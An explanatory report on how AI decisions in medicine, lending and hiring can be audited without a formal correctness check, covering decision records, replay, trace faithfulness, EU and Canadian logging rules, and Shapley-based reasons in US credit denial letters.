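# Auditing AI decisions that have no formal correctness check: medicine, credit and hiring

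## What a correctness check is, and why medicine, credit and hiring lack one

Hospitals, lenders and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend treatments, score loan applications and sort job candidates. Patients and applicants, and the regulators who act for them, want to know whether those decisions are right. The usual way to find out is an audit, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against predefined standards. An auditor can run a mechanical test that settles whether a mathematical proof is correct, but has no such test for a loan refusal. The auditor of a loan refusal can often get an account of how the system reached its decision, and much law and engineering now rests on the hope that this account can replace the test. Whether it can depends on what the test provides.

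### Formal verification

A decidable correctness check is a procedure that always finishes and determines whether an output meets a precise specification. For example, anyone can check the claimed factors of a large number by multiplying them together and comparing the result with the original number. The check works whether the factors came from a theorem, a computer or a lucky guess.

Formal verification extends this to much harder claims by producing a computer-checkable proof that a system or an output meets its specification. Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking so many steps by hand is impractical, so mathematicians use software called a proof assistant, of which Lean is the most popular. The user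 writes the statement of a theorem and, separately, its proof. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, then checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge published no paper in ordinary language to go with it, as Landymore reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons: experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis;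 dozens of people had compiled the code; two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement; and the raw proof passed several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records a separate run on university servers, in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

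None of the four grounds concerns Claude. Nobody had to know what the model tried first, which ideas it dropped or whether its written reasoning matched its internal computation. Nobody had to trust Alpöge either, because the same 17 million lines would have passed the same check if a fraudster had typed them.

A formal check still requires some trust in two things, the first of which is the checking software. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. The remedy was more checkers, including one Breitner wrote that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

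The other is the specification, which is harder to secure. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, has a two-line attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it lets the variables be zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That error would be discovered, because Lean accepts no proof of a false statement. A statement that is true but different from the intended one is more dangerous. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. In those cases Lean had correctly checked a proof, but of a different statement. The risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because the project behind *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had written the formal statement well before anyone had a proof to fit to it.

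The check also doesn't help anyone understand the result. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof ought to be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs so far do neither. This is a strong complaint about mathematics, but the episode is useful to auditors because it shows that people can be certain a result is correct with hardly any account of why it holds. In medicine, credit and hiring, auditors are usually offered an explanation of a decision with little certainty that the decision is correct.

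### Why a treatment, a loan or a job has no such check

Take statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs that doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks and strokes. For a patient who has had neither, the decision turns largely on an equation that converts age, blood pressure, cholesterol and other facts into a probability of such an event within ten years. Above a threshold, the doctor recommends the drug. Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, applied the newest American equation and its 5% threshold to 6,098 adults whom researchers had followed for a median of ten years. The rule favoured a statin for 3,073 of them, and 9.8% of that group went on to have an event. Among the 3,025 below the threshold, 66 people had one anyway. (About one participant in six already took a statin at the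 start, which may have lowered these counts.)

The equation was fairly accurate. In every risk band, the number of observed events was between 0.81 and 1.15 times the number predicted. But an accurate risk of 8% does not identify which eight patients in a hundred will have a heart attack, and nobody can know that on the day of the prescription. If a patient takes the drug and stays well, nobody can tell even later whether the drug prevented a heart attack or the patient was never going to have one.

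A lender similarly has to use an applicant's salary, debts and payment history to predict whether she will repay. If it refuses her, it never finds out whether she would have repaid, because it sees outcomes only for the people it approves (the problem of selective labels). An employer must also decide what to predict. A good hire might be someone who gets a high rating from a supervisor after a year, stays for five years, or sells a lot. Each choice is a different specification, so two sensible employers could rank the same applicants differently without either making a mistake.

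A field can write down its standard, and a computer could then decide whether, for example, a statin recommendation conforms to the current guideline. But conformity would not establish that the recommendation is correct, because the result can change with the guideline while the patient stays the same. In *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026) applied two successive American guidelines to the same survey of adults aged 30 to 79. The older guideline made 39.8% of them eligible for a statin and the newer one 54.3%, with 16.5% of adults becoming newly eligible. Saldivar Murphy and colleagues, who compared only the risk equations and thresholds and took the older thresholds from 2013, found that recommendations fell slightly, from 55.2% to 50.4%. So even the direction of the change depends on which parts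 of the guidance one encodes.

Doctors judging individual cases also differ. HealthBench is a large dataset in which physicians mark whether an AI system's answer to a health question meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, most of which had only two graders. Little of this came from some physicians being consistently stricter than others, since the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the marks. The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, so their disagreement doesn't show that medicine has no standards. Missing context more than doubled the odds of a split, so better information would remove some of the disagreement, but not the part that comes from the patient. *Enhancing therapeutic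 reasoning*, a paper on teaching prescribing, points out that choosing a treatment, unlike making a diagnosis, involves the patient's preferences and practical constraints. *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis made by physicians* says it is sometimes "very difficult" to judge whether a therapeutic decision is correct or best.

### Three notions of a correct decision

So far, this report has used "correct" in more than one sense. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define two standards of correctness and compare both with the system's actual decision. For a loan, 1 stands for both "repays" and "approve", and 0 for both "defaults" and "refuse".

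The normatively correct lending decision is to approve everyone who would repay and nobody else. Formally, the correct decision for person i is d∗(i) = y(i), where y(i) is the unobserved fact of whether she would repay.

The epistemically correct decision is the best one given the evidence. Let x be the applicant's true features and p(x) the probability that someone with those features repays. The decision is 1 (lend) if p(x) exceeds a threshold τ, and 0 (refuse) otherwise. The threshold reflects how much risk of error the lender accepts, and Freiesleben and colleagues regard setting it as an ethical choice.

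The lender's actual decision applies the same threshold τ to a probability p̂ that a trained model estimates from recorded features x̃, which may contain mistakes. The decision is 1 if p̂(x̃) exceeds τ.

Suppose an applicant, Dana, asks for a loan that will earn the lender $500 if she repays and cost it $4,500 if she defaults. If p is the probability that she repays, the lender's expected gain is 500p − 4,500(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.90, so the lender sets its approval threshold, τ, at 0.90. Among people with Dana's true features, 94% repay, and the model estimates 0.93 from her true record. The lender's file may contain a missed payment that belongs to another woman of the same name, which would lower the estimate to 0.86. Dana may also lose her job next spring and default.

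| Lender's file | Would Dana repay? | p(x) | Model's estimate | Actual decision | Normatively | Epistemically |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | 0.94 | 0.93 | Approve | Correct | Correct |
| Accurate | No | 0.94 | 0.93 | Approve | Incorrect | Correct |
| Wrong | Yes | 0.94 | 0.86 | Refuse | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Wrong | No | 0.94 | 0.86 | Refuse | Correct | Incorrect |

The last row is awkward because the lender confused Dana with a stranger and, by luck, avoided a loss. The second row is an ordinary cost of lending, because a lender that applied its rule perfectly to a hundred applicants like Dana would still approve about six who default. A more cautious lender with a threshold of 0.95 would be epistemically correct to refuse her on the same evidence.

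Of these quantities, only the actual decision can be computed. Anyone with the model, the file and the threshold can recalculate it and confirm that the software followed its rule, so part of the decision can be formally checked. Nobody can look up y(i) or p(x) on the day of the decision. Lenders estimate p(x), and models that fit the data equally well may put the same applicant on opposite sides of the threshold. Both standards of correctness also take the lender's aims as given, so neither accounts for objections that the threshold is too strict or that using a particular feature is unjust.

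### What an auditor can ask

A trace is any account of how a system reached a particular decision: a log, a list of factors, a statement of what change would have altered the result, or the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. A system is traceable if such an account can be produced for each of its decisions, and explainable if people can understand how it works. Auditability is broader. Verma and colleagues define a system as auditable if it can be evaluated systematically and independently against predefined standards, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. They count traceability among the things that make such an evaluation possible.

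A trace can be plausible, faithful or sound, and these qualities are easily confused. It is plausible if it convinces a reader. It is faithful if the reasons it states are the ones that moved the model's output. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) propose testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes too. A trace is sound if its reasons are good and lawful grounds for the decision by the standards of the field. Nwadike and colleagues use a related term, validity, for reasoning whose steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another. They recommend checking validity mechanically where possible, as with arithmetic or a formal proof, and treat a judge's scores against a written rubric as weaker evidence. Most reasons for a treatment, a loan or a hire can be checked only by the weaker method.

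Dana's refusal shows that a reason can have some of these properties without the others. If the lender tells her she was refused because of a missed payment, the reason is plausible. It is also faithful, because deleting the entry raises the estimate from 0.86 to 0.93 and reverses the decision. But it is unsound, because the missed payment was another woman's and does not justify refusing Dana. If the model had instead lowered her estimate because of her postcode and the lender's letter had cited her income, the reason given might have been just as plausible, but it would have been unfaithful.

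An audit of a single decision can therefore put four questions:

1. Record: what was done? Which data, which version of the model and which threshold produced the result, and who acted on it?
2. Faithfulness: did the stated reasons move the decision?
3. Soundness: are they good and lawful reasons by the standards of the field?
4. Correctness: was the decision right, normatively or epistemically?

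A formal check answers the fourth question, relative to its specification, and makes the other three unnecessary. To do the same, a trace would have to answer the fourth question for an outsider who trusts neither the system nor its owner. No trace can show that a decision is normatively correct on the day it is made, because y(i) is not among the information available to the system. A trace could at most establish epistemic correctness, and only by answering all three of the other questions. Without a reliable record, the auditor may be examining reasons for some other decision. If the reasons are unfaithful, they don't show what the model did, however sensible they sound. Faithful reasons may still be bad, so the auditor has to judge their quality too.

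Good answers to the questions of record, faithfulness and soundness still do not establish how much weight a reason should get. High debt is a sound reason for caution about a borrower, and a model may really have relied on it, but a list of reasons does not show whether it should lower her chance of repayment by two points or by eight. If her chance is 0.94 before debt is counted and the approval line is 0.90, she is approved in the first case and denied in the second. The substitution question is whether someone with no reason to take the system's word can use a trace to answer the three questions well enough to justify believing that the decision was epistemically correct.

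## Records from which a decision can be reconstructed

An auditor has to establish what happened to Dana's application before judging whether the lender was right to refuse her. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including its inputs, the context the system looked up, the other software it called, its output and any human intervention. Their survey covers trading agents, which are language models that read market news and place orders, but the test suits lenders equally well.

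### A loan denial, field by field

Suppose Dana's lender uses two models. A language model reads her documents and requests her file from a credit bureau (engineers call such a request a tool call). A scoring model then turns the figures into a probability that she will repay. An invented record of her refusal might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Application form, bank statements, and the bureau's reply of March 3 showing one missed payment | What did the lender believe about Dana, and who supplied it? |
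| Model and prompt version | Scoring model 4.2; language model build and settings; instruction text no. 17 | Which system would an auditor have to rerun? |
| Retrieved documents | Lending policy on freelance income, January edition | Did the model work from the current policy? |
| Tool calls | Bureau search by name and city, without date of birth | How did another woman's missed payment get into the file? |
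| Score and threshold | 0.86 against 0.90 | Did the software compare the numbers correctly, and how close was the case? |
| Rules applied | Scores from 0.85 to 0.90 go to a loan officer | Why did a person see this application? |
| Human action | Officer 31 confirmed the refusal after 40 seconds and left no note | Who could have changed the result? |
| Seal | A fingerprint of all the fields above, lodged with an outside firm | Has anyone altered the record since? |

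The lender has to keep the original material, because a summary or a fresh copy may not match it. If Dana complains in June, the bureau may have corrected its file by then. A new search would produce a score of 0.93, and the refusal would look like a software fault. The stored reply shows that the missed payment came from the bureau, and the stored search shows that the lender never sent a date of birth. If the lender had kept only "missed payments: 1", the auditor could confirm the arithmetic but would never find the mix-up.

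The entry for human action is easy to fill in badly. The privacy association IAPP, in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, points out that companies often offer an organizational chart as proof of oversight, when they need to show who the reviewer is, what authority that person has to decide, what triggers a review and how it is escalated. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what, which logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss. In Dana's record, "confirmed" does not show whether Officer 31 knew that she could overturn the score.

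Ordinary logs contain much less than this table. *Brain API* (2026) describes software that controls what AI agents may do, and compares its full decision record with the log of a standard checker that accepts or rejects one proposed action at a time. Of six questions an auditor might ask, all six could be answered from the full record and two from the standard log, which did not show which alternatives existed or why the system chose one of them. The paper also reports recomputing ten decisions from their records and matching all ten, but the method was to pick the top-ranked option among those the record marked as permitted. This shows only that a record is consistent with itself, as confirming that 0.86 is less than 0.90 would in Dana's case.

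### Protection against alteration

The fingerprint in the last row is a hash, a short string computed from the record that changes if anyone edits a single character. If an outside firm holds a copy of the hash, the lender cannot rewrite the entry after a complaint without being detected. Engineers are still drafting common formats for such records. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) cites two drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. One covers agents' audit logs, and the other covers receipts for approvals, declined actions and completed actions.

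A hash protects only what somebody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) separates the integrity of a log from its completeness, and notes that an AI agent often records its own approvals and may leave no trace of its actions anywhere else. The remedy is to compare the log with one that the agent does not write. Ren and colleagues use the invented example of a trading agent whose books show 3,000 shares while the broker's statement shows 2,800. Dana's auditor could ask the credit bureau for its list of searches. If the bureau logged two searches and the lender's sealed record contains one, the lender's record is incomplete even if the seal is intact.

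### Replay

An auditor who has the inputs and the model version can try to rerun the decision. This works well for a fixed scoring model. Suppose that, with Dana's other details held constant, the lender's model computes z = 2.59 − 0.77 × (missed payments) and converts it into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). One missed payment gives z = 1.82 and p = 0.86 on any day and any computer, apart from rounding. The auditor can also set the missed payments to zero and get p = 0.93.

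A language model writes its answer one piece of text at a time, usually by drawing each piece at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely piece. Even then, identical requests can produce different answers. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size slightly changes the computed numbers. When two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then changes too. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

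Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on financial tasks, repeating each condition 16 times. At temperature zero, two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave identical text every time. A model with 120 billion parameters gave identical text in only 12.5% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5% to 36%. One changed character counted as a difference, so two refusals worded differently would count as different even though the decision was the same. Five models are also too few to show that size caused the variation. Thinking Machines Lab got exact repetition by rewriting the software so that batch size no longer affected the result, so the problem is partly an engineering one.

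A replay can also fail for reasons other than randomness. Vendors update the models they host, and as Ren and colleagues point out, the version a firm tested may not be the one now running. If a system searches a policy library before answering, a replay also needs the same passages in the same order. Khatchadourian and Franco therefore stored the edition of the document collection and the source of each passage, along with software versions and settings. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, a false note saved on Monday can affect a decision on Friday without appearing in Friday's request.

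If a replay gives a different answer, the auditor cannot tell from that alone whether the record is false or the model's output varied. Running Dana's application a hundred times would be more informative. If thirty of the runs ended in approval, her refusal depended partly on chance, and she would have good reason to object even if every entry in the record were accurate.

Few systems keep enough records to reconstruct a decision. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of evidence that a reviewer of a trading agent needs, and none of the studies they reviewed recorded all ten. The studies most often recorded the agent's own statement of its reasons and confidence, and least often recorded a rerun on identical inputs.

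### TRACE: a form for recording reasons

Two recent designs try to record the reasoning itself in a form that others can inspect. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) defines a structured record for each claim that an AI system relies on. The record has fields for the claim, its type (such as a prediction or a causal claim), the premises, the unstated assumption that links them to the claim, the evidence, the objections and the missing information. It also includes a verdict, any tests the claim failed, and the version of the policy that set those tests.

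In one example, TRACE takes the argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise maths scores, because pupils who take lessons score higher, and splits it into separate claims. It provisionally accepts that these pupils score higher. It defers the claim that lessons cause the difference and names the evidence that would settle it, such as a trial that assigns lessons at random. It rejects the funding conclusion as stated because that conclusion rests on the unproven causal claim. In Dana's case, the same form would make explicit the assumption that the missed payment is hers, which a lender's file normally leaves unstated.

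Under the rule that goes with the form, a system may not store a memory or approve a plan until a record with a verdict exists. Nobody can edit a stored record, and corrections are added as new revisions. Software that acts on a record must treat an incomplete record as a reason not to act, and it adds its action to the record afterwards. The verdict covers only how well a claim is supported, so a cautious lender could still decline to act on a claim that passed.

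Chang and Chang say that TRACE scores measure compliance with a declared policy, not the quality of reasoning. A lender's records could therefore score well under a policy that treats an applicant's postcode as strong evidence. A language model may also fill in many of the fields. Chang and Chang answer that typed fields at least give others something definite to check, and that users must measure how reliably the model fills them in. They have specified tests for this but have not yet reported results.

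### TRUST: many auditors for one chain of reasoning

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of checking a written chain of reasoning among many auditors. A language model first breaks the chain into a graph with five levels: goal, strategy, tactic, step and single operation. Links in the graph show which parts depend on which. The system then sends arithmetic to programs, routine judgments to other language models and hard judgments to people. Several auditors vote on each part without seeing one another's votes, and a weighted count of the parts that pass determines whether the whole chain passes. The system stores the votes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Each auditor sees only some of the reasoning, which protects the developer's trade secrets but may also hide errors. For example, an auditor who sees only "one missed payment" cannot notice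 that the address elsewhere in the file is not Dana's.

The argument for having auditors vote is probabilistic. If k auditors err independently, each with probability ε, the chance that at least q of them are right is the sum, from c = q to k, of C(k, c)(1 − ε)^c ε^(k−c), where C(k, c) is the number of ways to choose c auditors from k. With five auditors, a 5% error rate and a quorum of three, that chance is 99.9%. Huang and colleagues use the 5% rate for language models in a worked example that also assumes honest people err 30% of the time and each human auditor has a 10% chance of being malicious. They separately claim that TRUST stays correct with up to 30% malicious participants.

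The measured results are much less impressive. On 200 reasoning chains with known errors, TRUST judged 72.4% correctly, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote among language models and 67.7% for the best single model. When the experimenters flipped a fifth of the votes, TRUST fell to 63.4% and the majority vote to 61.4%. The five best single models were right about 66% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, a majority of the five would be right about 78% of the time. The actual majority vote did barely better than the best single model, which suggests that the models tend to make the same mistakes, and adding voters does little to correct those.

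In a separate test for bias, TRUST scored 34.1%, while one model working alone scored 60.9% but strongly favoured its own reasoning. The best result came when 15 doctoral students checked ten school maths problems alongside the automated auditors. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, TRUST reached 0.89, compared with 0.77 for people alone. The score dropped to 0.40 when the experimenters cut the reasoning at random or fixed points instead of by its structure, so the graph matters. But the maths problems had known answers. Whether one missed payment justifies refusing credit has no known answer, so a vote among auditors would measure only how far they agree.

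### Logging duties and evidence split between vendors

The European Union's AI Act imposes a logging duty on "high-risk" systems, which include those that score borrowers or screen job applicants. Article 12, in the European Commission's official text, requires such systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and major changes, and to monitoring the system in use. Only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, does the article list minimum contents: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. A lender's log could therefore satisfy Article 12 without containing every field in Dana's record. (The duty applies from December 2, 2027 for most of these uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products,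 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.)

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require the provider of a system and the organization that uses it to keep its logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. A rejected job applicant who complains after a year may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the logs.

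Canada's rules are organized around the model. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect for all federally regulated banks and insurers on May 1, 2027. The 2017 version was for deposit-taking institutions. For each model that carries more than negligible risk, including models bought from vendors, the institution should record the version, deployment date, data sources, dependencies, approved uses and known limitations. It should also keep retired models for a set period. Dana's auditor could use these records to find out which model was running on March 3 and perhaps to run it again. But the list does not include her inputs, her score or the officer's action, so a bank could record everything on it and still be unable to reconstruct her refusal.

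Articles 19 and 26 cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", which matters when several companies supply one system. In Dana's case, the bureau has the search history, a software firm wrote the instructions to the language model, an AI company hosts that model, and the lender set the threshold. Piernot and Jankov observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that the organization that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. Companies that connect to an outside AI service often log what they send and receive, but not the model version, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that shaped the result.

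*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping records coherent across organizations. For a small lender, that may well be a vendor, but Dana's complaint goes to the lender. The lender has to settle access to the records by contract before the first decision, because it cannot later recover logs that were never kept.

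### What a complete record leaves open

If every vendor hands over its logs and every seal is intact, the auditor can establish that the lender received a particular file, ran a particular version, obtained a score of 0.86 and refused the application. The auditor can also use the logs to investigate why. For the scoring model, one rerun without the missed payment is enough to show that payment's effect. The language model is harder to investigate because its stated reasons are, in Ren and colleagues' words, "a claim to test, not a record". Protecting those reasons from alteration doesn't make them faithful to how the model reached its output. Locating a fault is also difficult, even with logs. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed runs by teams of AI agents, in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

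A complete record does not show that the decision was right, either. A later version of *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI models that calculate the stroke risk of a 58-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat. Both reach the correct score of 2 and recommend a drug to prevent blood clots. One applies each scoring rule to the patient's notes. The other confuses his age with his weight and a kidney test, skips a rule, merges two others, and infers high blood pressure from the kidney test although the notes state it directly. If the kidney result had been normal, the second model could have missed the high blood pressure and given too low a score.

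The hospital could keep equally complete records of both runs. An auditor can identify the bad run only because the scoring rules are written down, which also means a computer could check the score without reading either model's reasoning. Whether this man should take the drug also depends on his risk of bleeding and his preferences, neither of which the scoring rules cover.

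## The reasons given for a credit denial

Dana receives an adverse action notice rather than her lender's record. This is the letter in which a US lender gives a refused applicant the principal reasons for its decision. The lender's model may use dozens of inputs, but the letter has to summarize the reasons in a few phrases, such as "late payment on a past account". An auditor needs to know whether those phrases name what actually lowered her score.

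### What the notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, and a federal rule, Regulation B, sets out the details. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, list what counts as adverse action: refusing credit in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested, closing an account or worsening its terms, and refusing to raise a credit limit. A lender that takes adverse action must either state its reasons or tell the applicant she may ask for them.

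The law requires the reasons for a credit denial to be faithful, in the sense used in this report. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) quotes the regulation's official interpretation, which says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under the same interpretation, a lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. A note to the regulation's sample forms, reproduced by CustomsMobile, adds that a lender cannot meet the duty by ticking a listed reason that was not the factor it used.

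The requirements for the content of the reasons are much looser. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method of selecting reasons. The interpretation gives two methods as examples. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and names the factors on which she fell furthest short. The other uses the average among all applicants instead.

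Congress required the notice for two purposes, which sometimes diverge. A 1976 Senate report argued that lenders who have to explain their decisions will be less willing to discriminate. Congress also meant the notice to show applicants where they fell short, so that they could improve their credit record or correct mistakes in it. Dana needs the notice to serve this second purpose. If her letter cites a missed payment, she has a reason to check her credit file, where she will find another woman's debt listed by mistake.

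### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues Regulation B, published circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders that use complex algorithms have the same duty as other lenders to give accurate reasons. It withdrew both in May 2025, along with much of its other guidance. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the withdrawal did not change the statute or the official interpretation, so a lender still cannot excuse a vague notice by saying that its model is too complicated.

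In April 2026 the bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that harmed a protected group much more than others, even if nobody intended it. The new rule kept the notices and the ban on disparate treatment (treating someone worse because of a protected trait). The notices now matter more, because a challenger who relies on Regulation B must show how the lender treated a person, and the stated reasons are an obvious place to start.

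Bank supervisors have said little about whether those reasons match the model. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, reports that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, so it wouldn't apply to a language model that drafts Dana's letter.

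On November 4 the OCC, which charters and supervises national banks, issued a separate framework for AI, which the current administration calls "super intelligence". The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework as support for examiners who evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. That business includes credit decisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

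Later that month, the advocacy group Better Markets complained that the framework ignores the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. Better Markets' *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026), a letter from August, describes the group as a nonprofit that has worked for 15 years for a financial system that serves ordinary families and small businesses.

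Regulation B already guarantees most applicants a statement of reasons, so demanding audits would change more than demanding reasons. A lender can send a specific reason that has little to do with how its model reached the decision, and the applicant cannot tell. Someone with access to the model would have to test whether the reason is accurate.

### How a score becomes a list of reasons

Nair and colleagues, who worked on model risk at Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for selecting the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure takes the model's estimate of p, the probability that the applicant will default, and converts it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the scale on which lenders usually fit such models. Higher log-odds mean higher risk. Dana's lender put her chance of repaying at 0.86, so her chance of default was 0.14 and her log-odds were −1.82.

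The lender then picks a reference, the profile of an applicant it would approve, and divides the gap in log-odds between the refused applicant and the reference among the factors on which they differ. If the model adds up separate effects, each factor's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two applicants on that factor. In Dana's model, each missed payment adds 0.77 to the log-odds of default. If the reference differs from Dana only in having no missed payment, her one missed payment accounts for the whole gap of 0.77.

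Many models also contain interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a short credit history and high utilization (using a large share of one's credit limit) might have no effect separately but together add 4 to the log-odds. To divide the 4 between them, we can turn the approved applicant into the refused one by changing one factor at a time. The first change has no effect, so whichever factor changes second is assigned all 4. Averaging over both orders assigns 2 to each factor.

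This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. For m factors, the share of factor k is

E(k) = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [f(S with k) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of factors that does not contain k. Here f(S) is the log-odds when the factors in S have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference's values, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the factors in S change before k does. The shares always add up to the whole gap. An exact calculation needs the score of every mixture of the two profiles, or 2^m scores, so ten factors require 1,024.

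The full procedure has four steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that a lender can communicate, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose an approved reference applicant.
3. Average each factor's effect over all the orders in which the factors can change from the reference's values to the applicant's.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

The arithmetic in step 3 is exact, but its result depends on choices in steps 1 and 2 that the arithmetic cannot justify, such as which reference applicant to use. Suppose that each percentage point of utilization adds 0.03 to the log-odds, each extra $1,000 of income subtracts 0.02, and a lender refuses someone with 70% utilization and an income of $45,000. Compared with a very strong applicant, who has 30% utilization and earns $150,000, income accounts for 2.1 of the gap and utilization for 1.2, so the letter lists income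 first. Compared with someone who barely passed, with 40% utilization and an income of $55,000, income accounts for 0.2 and utilization for 0.9, so the letter lists utilization first. The model and the refused applicant are the same in both cases, and the shares add up exactly in both.

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open. They report that lenders commonly use a reference with the best or nearly the best values, suggest that medians might be more reasonable, and use the 75th percentile of each input in their own illustration. They also consider the approved profile nearest to the applicant, which would show the smallest change that would have led to approval (a counterfactual). But the approval boundary is itself an estimate, and using a different reference for each customer is hard to explain. Shanklin and colleagues make a good case for a reference close to the boundary.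 The letter has to explain why the lender refused this person instead of approving her, and a comparison with an excellent applicant does not explain that.

The reasons also depend on how the lender groups its inputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large share for a group of inputs about revolving credit does not show whether the trouble was high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. Calculating a share for each input and adding them up does not generally give the share the group would get as a single factor. Suppose three inputs add 3 to the log-odds only when all three are adverse. Treated separately, each gets 1, so two of them together get 2. If the lender first combines those two into one factor, the 3 is divided between two factors, and the combined factor gets 1.5. A lender could therefore change the order of its reasons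 by regrouping its inputs, without changing the model.

### When the notice names the less useful factors

Shanklin and colleagues show that a correct Shapley calculation can produce an unhelpful denial letter when features interact. In their example, an applicant's short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to her log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Her delinquency (a seriously late payment) adds 3, and her many recent inquiries from other lenders add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally between credit history and utilization, so a lender that names the two largest reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. The letter leaves out utilization, even though lowering it would reduce her log-odds more than fixing either listed reason.

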